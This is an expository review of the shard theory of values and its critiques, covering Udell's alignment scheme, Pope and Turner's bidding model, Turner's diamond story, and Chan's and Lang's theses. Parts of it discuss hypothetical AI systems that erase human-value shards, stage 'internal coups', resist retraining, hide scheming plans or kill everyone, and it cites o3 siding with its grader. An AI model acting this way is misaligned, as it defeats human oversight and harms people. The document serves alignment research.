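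But that result assumes that both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. Kaczmarek and colleagues can guarantee each theory a share because they are designing a procedure for the donor to follow, but shards have no such guarantee. Suppose the alien shards could remove the human-value shards by force and lose only 0.1 per cent of the resources in the struggle. A deal would then save that 0.1 per cent, and the human-value shards would get a hundredth of it, or 0.001 per cent of the total. Even that might be a vast amount, so Udell's argument can still hold when the human-value shards are in a very weak bargaining position, but it fails if the alien shards would lose nothing in the struggle.

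### Desires that an agent might erase

In his comment, Byrnes suggested that a capable system might make itself more coherent by erasing some of its desires, possibly including those concerned with human flourishing. People try to erase desires when they give up junk food or work at being less selfish, and they manage it with ordinary tricks.

Byrnes thought giving the system a strong preference against such erasure was promising, but he knew of no plan for doing so. He also thought preferences about one's own preferences were harder to train. A trainer can roughly guess what a system is thinking about when it attends to something it can see, and reward it accordingly, but would need powerful tools for reading its thoughts when it is examining its own desires. Another commenter suggested that reinforcement can also shape how values interact, so the two problems might have one solution.

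Udell addressed the worry when a different reader asked what would stop the other shards from extinguishing the human ones. He replied that nothing would, except that the human shards would fight for their own interests with some success. He then asked why people have a complex balance of values if one shard usually eliminates the rest. But people have little power to edit their own brains, so the survival of their many values is weak evidence about a system that can rewrite itself. Udell accepted that people with such power might end up keeping only one part of their values, though he didn't expect it. A commenter on the same page did expect this in their own case, saying they would keep a handful of goals, such as having a positive impact, and discard desires like the one for good food.

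A shard's size may be a poor guide to whether it survives. Nate Soares (2022), in *Niceness is unnatural*, describes a person who greatly enjoys mocking the other side but has a slight doubt about it, and on reflection gives it up, so the stronger value loses. This kind of reflection could help a small human-value shard as easily as harm it, but the example undermines the idea that a shard of a given weight is guaranteed a given share in the bargain.

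Soares also imagines an AI whose kindness is active only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. On noticing this, the AI might extend its kindness to distant people or discard it. Udell's theory of reflection doesn't predict which, because it leaves unfamiliar situations undetermined. Almost everything a superintelligent system might do with the future would be unfamiliar, so Udell's hope for AI depends on the part of the rule he calls unimportant.

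*Value drift threat models*, a LessWrong post from May 2023, describes how a system with a thousand shards, exactly one of them perfectly aligned with humans, could lose that shard without any struggle. The system might build a successor, which builds another, each with a slightly different concept of caring for humans. Tool-building and power-seeking would persist because they are useful almost everywhere, but nothing outside the system would correct the drift in its care for humans. The shards active while it designs a successor might also differ from those active in its ordinary work, much as people who write moral philosophy tend to forget about fun. Some values also depend on a particular way of thinking, so a system that suddenly became far more intelligent might lose them. Udell told the post's author that this last danger was the law school problem in other words. The student in that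 problem sees the danger coming, but the post's author doubted that the first such system would, unless someone had trained it to.

### The alignment scheme and its conditions

By the end of August 2022, Udell had set out a plan in *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme*. Researchers would learn how training produces values, build tools for reading a language model's written reasoning, and use both to give the model a target value such as niceness or corrigibility (a willingness to let people modify the model). They would then use the resulting model to help solve the rest of the alignment problem. Udell admitted that the preparatory steps contained almost all of the original problem.

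Wentworth, Udell's mentor, objected mainly to the reliance on written reasoning. He argued that words are only a trace of a model's thoughts, and that its values don't take the form of English inside the network. Udell called this a serious worry. His group hoped to make the model do as much of its thinking as possible in writing, by limiting how much it could compute between written steps, and to examine the rest with other tools.

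Soares remained unconvinced by Udell's summary of the theory and asked what would have to be true of the world for such a plan to work. Udell and the researcher Thomas Kwa spent an hour listing difficulties, and Kwa published the result in September as *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* (Kwa, 2022). They listed 19 conditions for one version of the plan, 10 from Udell and 9 from Kwa.

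| Stage of the plan | Udell's conditions | Kwa's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how reward shapes behaviour in current models | The models are capable enough to have interesting shards; researchers can find quantitative regularities; these also hold for stronger models and other training settings | The regularities aren't hopelessly complicated; researchers can work backwards from a desired shard to the training that produces it |
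| Instil corrigibility in a powerful model | Training offers enough control to specify corrigibility; corrigibility isn't too hard to pin down | The model's design doesn't work strongly against it; methods from weaker models carry over; there is enough training time |
| Scale the model up to superintelligence | Shards remain a good description; researchers choose and instil the right ones; tools can expose a model that is only playing along; human values carry over to new situations; a few shards don't kill off the rest | Predictable bargaining comes before unpredictable philosophy; it reliably turns shards into the intended values; corrigibility survives it; the system remains useful |

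In his August argument, Udell had largely assumed the last of his conditions in the table. Kwa's doubts went further, since he wasn't convinced that negotiation between shards could fully explain people's values. He traced his own concern for animals to its status in his culture, to an abstract comparison with human suffering, and to a month as a vegan, after which he trusted his moral intuitions more. He thought this was more complicated than a shard against animal suffering defeating its rivals. He considered it very likely that important forces other than bargaining also shape values, in which case the plan can fail in more ways.

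Kwa also described how corrigibility shards could lose even if bargaining does occur. The observations that activate them might never appear in new situations, they might fail to protect their own goals from modification, or they might stay simple while other shards grow more intelligent. They could also be so successful that the system stops being useful. If they can veto any plan that works against humans, more powerful planning might produce fewer and fewer plans they accept.

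## How later accounts changed the theory

### A planner that the shards share

*The shard theory of human values*, Pope and Turner's essay in the *Shard Theory* sequence, starts from the same assumptions about the brain as Udell's overview. Its main example is a baby who drinks from a juice pouch, while Udell's is a baby who sucks a lollipop. The two babies learn in much the same way at first, but the accounts differ once the baby starts to plan.

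Suppose the baby already has a reflex to grab and drink any juice in front of him. A pouch is within reach behind him, and his world model represents it there. He happens to turn around, seeing the pouch triggers the reflex, and the juice reinforces both the turn and the grab. After enough repetitions, believing there is juice behind him triggers the shard and makes him turn, whereas before only seeing juice could trigger it.

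The baby next develops crude planning. He has learned through self-supervised learning what his movements lead to, so he can acquire a subshard such as "if this movement would bring a pouch into view, make it". He is also developing other shards. If he turns towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back to the juice, he may get neither, so reinforcement favours sticking to one plan. Pope and Turner describe the choice of plan as bidding. An active juice shard makes the planner more likely to adopt plans that the world model predicts will end in juice, and perhaps less likely to adopt others.

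In Udell's account, a shard has to become intelligent itself before it can pursue anything cleverly. In later accounts, even a simple shard can influence a clever plan, because all the shards share a planner and world model.

The bidding metaphor doesn't explain how the bids combine. One reader of the essay compared bidding to decision-making in the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Regions of the lamprey's brain send competing signals to mate, flee or track prey, and the striatum lets only the strongest through to the muscles. Pope and Turner don't commit to a rule like that. Leon Lang's *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023) describes a possible rule for artificial networks, in which each active shard adds to the log-probability of the actions it favours. Two shards that each double the odds of an action would then together quadruple them. Lang didn't know whether real networks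 work this way and thought researchers should look inside some to find out.

### Chains, subagents and utility functions

| | Udell, August 2022 | Pope and Turner, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What joins subshards into a shard | Each tends to set off the next | Similar events reinforced them |
| Large shards | They plan, scheme and negotiate | Some can plan, but none is a full subagent |
| Utility functions | Shards are a compressed version of one | Values bid for plans, while utility functions grade outcomes |
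| Moral reflection | Shards look for a policy they can all accept | Left for later |
| AI alignment | A few human-value shards could win a share of the future | Left for later |

The first difference affects how a researcher would look for a shard. Suppose a toddler can reach for a pouch or say "juice". She never does one as a step towards the other, but juice has reinforced both. Pope and Turner would count them as parts of one juice shard, whereas on Udell's definition they look like two shards. The researcher has to trace which computations trigger which to apply Udell's definition, but needs a record of the training to apply Pope and Turner's.

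Pope and Turner also deny that shards are full subagents, meaning separate agents inside the person with their own world models and mental workspaces. Turner had wanted to avoid suggesting a crowd of little people in the head. They think most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. When a reader asked about a complicated shard with a long planning horizon, such as one for making money on the stock market, Turner guessed that even the most advanced shards have no private world model, but said he knew relatively little about how they behave.

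Another reader thought private world models quite likely. People who are upset remember bad things more easily than people who are happy, so different moods seem to draw on different memories. A memory that licking juice tasted sweet is a tiny model of the world, and it contains nothing about when to say "thank you". On this view, shards differ in the information they hold as well as in what they favour. That would help the scheming shards Udell describes to hide their plans, but a shard with its own memories is still far from having its own planner. Byrnes, commenting on Udell's overview, found some of its humanlike descriptions of shards misleading, though he wasn't sure it mattered.

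The disagreement over utility functions is partly about definitions. Udell's *Shard Theory* describes shards as "what utility functions look like for bounded trained agents". A ranking of all possible worlds would be far too big for a brain, so the brain keeps a rough version in a few pieces. Each shard stands for one term, such as lollipops, which the agent learns to recognize in what it sees and hears. The reader who had called the overview "shard theory 201" objected that even the full ranking assumes too much, because the theorems requiring consistent preferences don't determine whether those preferences are over states of the world, whole histories, or something else.

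The same question applies to Pope and Turner's contrast between bidding and grading. Suppose the juice shard bids 3 for a drink when the baby sees juice and 1 when he only knows there is some in the kitchen, while a toy shard always bids 2 for a game. He drinks in the first case and plays in the second. No single ranking of "juice" and "game" gives both choices, but they fit a ranking with juice in sight first, the game second and juice from the kitchen third. A utility function can therefore reproduce the bids if outcomes can include what the baby could see.

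An agent that searched for whatever its internal grader scored highest might find ways to fool the grader. In the October 2022 post *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner asks why someone who values time with friends doesn't look for the plan that would best convince their future self that they were with friends. He answers that they can foresee that such a plan would lead to daydreaming, which the friend shard doesn't favour.

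Lang was unsure how far this generalises, because some game-playing systems, such as MuZero, do search for actions with a high predicted value. A commenter replied that a system can use a learned grader as a tool while most of its computation concerns something else, such as putting pressure on the opponent's queen. The remaining claim is about what the agent's plans aim at, and it is compatible with trained agents containing graders.

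### What counts as a value

Pope and Turner partly avoid the objection that "desires" would be a better word than "values". They observe that most people wouldn't list doughnuts among their values, so they use the term "doughnut shard". But they keep "human values" in their title and use "value" as broadly as Udell does.

One of the commenters who defended this usage under Udell's post set out four things that "human values" might mean:

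- what all humans who have ever lived care about in common
- an ethical consensus among some or all of humanity
- the principles that a particular person would state and endorse
- whatever mechanisms inside that person make them value things, endorsed or not

Shard theorists generally mean the last. Many people who ask for an AI that shares human values have the second or third in mind, and an explanation of how someone came to crave doughnuts may reveal little about those. Udell tried to get from the fourth sense to the third with his account of moral reflection. Pope and Turner put off discussing reflection, so their essay leaves out that step.

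### Bargaining returns in the diamond post

The break with Udell was only partial. Pope and Turner describe a shopper who skips the sweets aisle to avoid temptation. Seeing sweets would fully activate the sweet shard, so shards that can plan keep the shopper away. This is very close to Udell's drinker who stays out of bars, and both examples involve foresight but no bargain.

In his diamond post, Turner goes further and tells a story about how ordinary training might produce an AI that makes a great many diamonds. He chose diamonds because they are simpler than human values, and he lets the AI in the story kill everyone, since the only goal is diamonds.

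The designers start with a model that has learned about the world by prediction and by imitating people. They reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects. These rewards fit the rule "if there is a diamond, approach" but not "if something shines, approach". The penalties are meant to weaken the unwanted proxies that Udell expected an agent to pick up. Later, the designers offer the model a choice between two guaranteed diamonds and a 50 per cent chance of five, which is worth 2.5 on average. They reward it for taking the gamble and penalise it for taking the guaranteed two. This favours the parts of the diamond shard that push for more diamonds.

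Turner's story depends on the diamond shard becoming dominant before the others catch up. One commenter doubted that it would keep an early lead. Each training step strengthens everything in the network that would have contributed to the right action, and the commenter saw no clear reason why a step would favour the shard that was already ahead. The steps also get smaller as networks grow, so the order of learning might matter less in very large networks.

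In Turner's story, once the AI understands its own training, the shards that favour diamonds try to stop further training from strengthening the one that favours power. Turner imagines that some shards might attempt an "internal coup", suddenly changing the AI to give themselves more influence. The AI avoids such dangers by monitoring itself and restoring earlier versions. Its shards then reach what he calls a "values handshake".

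In Turner's example, one part of the diamond shard favours seeing diamonds and is active when some are near. It makes the AI stop to look at them and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. The AI could have fetched those first and then come back to look. Both parts of the shard do better under a more coherent policy, so they favour adopting one. Eventually the AI turns its shards into a single utility function that applies in every situation.

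Turner's story includes two of Udell's ideas, the agreement among shards and the blended utility function. Turner differs from Udell on how the utility function originates, since in his account the shards come first and build it late in the AI's development, but both expect much the same result. In December 2022 Turner added that the story wasn't meant to produce a pure diamond maximiser, which he thought would be extremely hard to do. The final utility function can therefore have terms for power and games as well as diamonds.

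The diamond example is easy because both shards get what they want once the AI changes the order. If two shards want the same materials for different purposes, one has to give something up. Turner doesn't say which shard would give something up, or how much. Lang interprets the handshake as dividing the future in proportion to each shard's chance of winning a fight.

The post also gives some reason to doubt Udell's hope that a few human-value shards could bargain for humanity. Only shards active at the time take part in the handshake, and Turner notes that a very weak shard might never connect to the AI's planning. The AI in his story has a weak shard for human approval, which is active mainly near humans in surroundings like those of its early training, and the AI still kills everyone. The example is fictional, and wanting approval is different from caring about people, but it shows how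 a shard can exist without influencing a crucial decision.

Turner later agreed, in an exchange with another commenter, that many kinds of shard-based mind would end up maximising expected utility. He imagined an agent with a shard for dogs and one for diamonds. If the agent daydreams about dogs at work, it ends up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds, so both shards have reason to stop the daydreaming. But they would reject any utility function they could foresee leading to an absurd outcome, such as a universe tiled with vaguely doglike shapes, and they wouldn't waste effort on situations they never expected to meet. The commenter replied that the shards might choose badly, that competition might rush them, and that a function that suited them could still be bad for people. Turner's answer relies on the shards' foresight, which is weakest in the unfamiliar situations they have least reason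 to plan for.

### Nine theses and ten claims

In December 2022, Lawrence Chan, who was not a member of Team Shard, condensed the theory into nine theses. Udell's overview already contained about half of them. People still used the list in March 2026, when a LessWrong discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, quoted it in full.

| Chan's thesis, paraphrased | In Udell's overview? |
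|---|---|
| 1. Agents are well described as made of shards | Yes |
| 2. Shards mostly care about things in the world model, rather than sensations or reward | Partly; a shard needs a concept of whatever activates it |
| 3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped | No; there is negotiation but no shared planner |
| 4. The reward function is a poor guide to what the agent pursues | Yes |
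| 5. Agentic shards will seize power | Partly; they get around simpler shards but bargain with one another |
| 6. Values depend heavily on the order of experience and little on the network's design | Partly; he applies one theory to brains and artificial networks |
| 7. Designers can reliably shape final values through the reward schedule | As a hope for future research |
| 8. Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal other than the intended one) isn't a problem for alignment | No; he argues that partial success is worth having |
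| 9. The theory describes human values well | Yes, with exceptions that he thought might refute it |

Theses 6 to 8 are the boldest. Chan agreed that some training schedule could in principle produce the values a designer wanted, but expected it to be very hard to find. He pointed to small networks that learned the same arithmetic task from the same data but reached different internal solutions depending on their random starting points. He also wanted a working definition of a shard, since nobody had a procedure for finding one in a network.

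Lang wrote his list of ten main claims, six of which don't mention shards, without first reading Chan's. He fully agreed with two of the ten, that training as a whole determines an agent's behaviour and that alignment researchers should study how people get their values. He tentatively accepted two more, that people learn most of their complex values during life and that shards are roughly sets of computations that once helped bring reward. Udell's overview contains or assumes all four.

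Lang took no side on the remaining six. Three concern reward design, graders and whether advanced AI will reason from consequences, topics the overview hardly discusses. The other three are about how shards combine, how they use a world model to pursue coherent plans, and whether they eventually settle on a utility function. Udell had versions of the last two. Lang thought each claim about shards built on the previous one and was more speculative.

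He also noticed that his definition of a shard predicts very little. If an agent makes a useless movement just before a reward, training may strengthen it, but the movement isn't part of a shard because it never helped the agent get the reward. The definition therefore predicts that trained agents contain some computations that belong to shards and some that don't, which rules out almost nothing. Lang reports that Turner thought calling shard theory a "theory" may have been a mistake.

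### When agentic shards take over

Chan's fifth thesis most undermines Udell's account of lasting bargains. An agentic shard, in Chan's sense, pursues a particular goal strategically in every situation. A health shard might steer someone away from sweet shops, so that the sweet shard never activates and gets no reinforcement, while the health shard keeps getting stronger.

Chan gave a toy model in which each shard has a score and the agent follows a shard with a probability that depends on the exponential of its score. Suppose two shards start with equal scores, so the agent follows each half the time. If the agentic shard gains a point a month and the other's score does not change, the agent follows the other about 5 per cent of the time after three months and less than 1 per cent after five.

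However, the toy model leaves out context. The sweet shard's own score hasn't fallen, so the shard could be as strong as ever if the person walked into the shop. The shard disappears only if something also erodes unused parts of the network, as some training methods do.

Udell expected human-value shards to bargain "after all the shards in the RL agent get smarter". If agentic shards take over, it is doubtful that all of them will get smarter, because shards that become strategic early can keep the rest from growing. Any later bargain would then be among the shards that took over. A human-value shard would have to become agentic early, or matter to one that did. An early bargain wouldn't be enough unless the parties could fix its terms, because each reinforcement event might change their relative strength. Turner's handshake would fix the terms, but it comes near the end of his story. Chan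 was undecided about whether shards would grab power or merge and reconcile, and merging would give weak shards a better chance.

### The missing middle

Richard Ngo complained that shard theory redescribed an old assumption, that neural networks are sets of heuristics, or rules of thumb. He favored a version in which heuristics combine into subagents, which combine into larger ones that pursue goals more and more consistently. Marvin Minsky had described intelligence in a similar way in *The Society of Mind*. A person's ordinary concern for others, for example, might grow by such steps into a utilitarian outlook that applies everywhere. Ngo argued that the theory's defenders, by insisting that shards are not full subagents, were neglecting its most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from shards.

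Another critic illustrated the problem with Turner's diamond post, which begins with rules like "if a diamond is near, go to it" and ends with shards that negotiate. People already knew that AI might begin as a bundle of heuristics and end as a rational agent, but not what happened in between. The critic said shard theory leaves the same gap in its account of the agent's mind. Udell's overview also doesn't explain how the baby's lollipop habits become the adult's scheming shards.

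Turner answered the second critic by quoting the juice-pouch passage, where the baby goes from a reflex to acting on a belief and then to simple planning, which fills in part of the gap. A commenter on Lang's post suggested that training might drive the next part by making shards care more about outcomes, since shards tend to steer towards whatever reinforced them and do so best when they are sensitive to the effects of the agent's choices. Neither account explains how a shard comes to model its rivals or keep a promise to them. Turner agreed that a substantial gap remained and said he had been working on pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, for how shards might plan reflectively.

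He told Ngo that he had written about the question but had burned out before getting past the introductory material. Some people had told him that everyone already knew the theory, though they didn't seem to understand it. He had also come to think that developing the theory further mattered less than checking whether real networks contain several goals that depend on the situation. The cheese-maze experiment later supported the idea that they do. He still thought his view differed from the old assumption, because people usually used "heuristics" to mean shallow statistical rules, whereas he meant rules that interlock and gradually build up intelligence.

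The person who started the March 2026 discussion returned to the same gap, asking whether chain-of-thought, the written reasoning that language models produce before they answer, now allowed a better test of the nine theses. One respondent called shard theory "dangerously incomplete". They thought it described current language models fairly well, since these models are not maximisers and don't treat reward as their goal, but expected both facts to change as models become more intelligent and reflective. Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with its grader during training, which suggests that models may already be starting to treat reward as their goal. The respondents argued from general considerations and didn't examine any model's written reasoning.

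The questioner used to object that an agentic shard would eventually seize control, and was now puzzled to find that claim among the theory's own theses. It was unclear whether shard theory described only an intermediate stage or still held afterwards. A reader of Chan's post had earlier suggested that it still holds, because an agent's planning and evaluation are made of shards. But if those shards work together so closely that the agent behaves like a maximiser in every situation, researchers can no longer detect them from its behaviour. They would have to find the shards inside the network, or show that the agent's final goal depended on which shards it had earlier.
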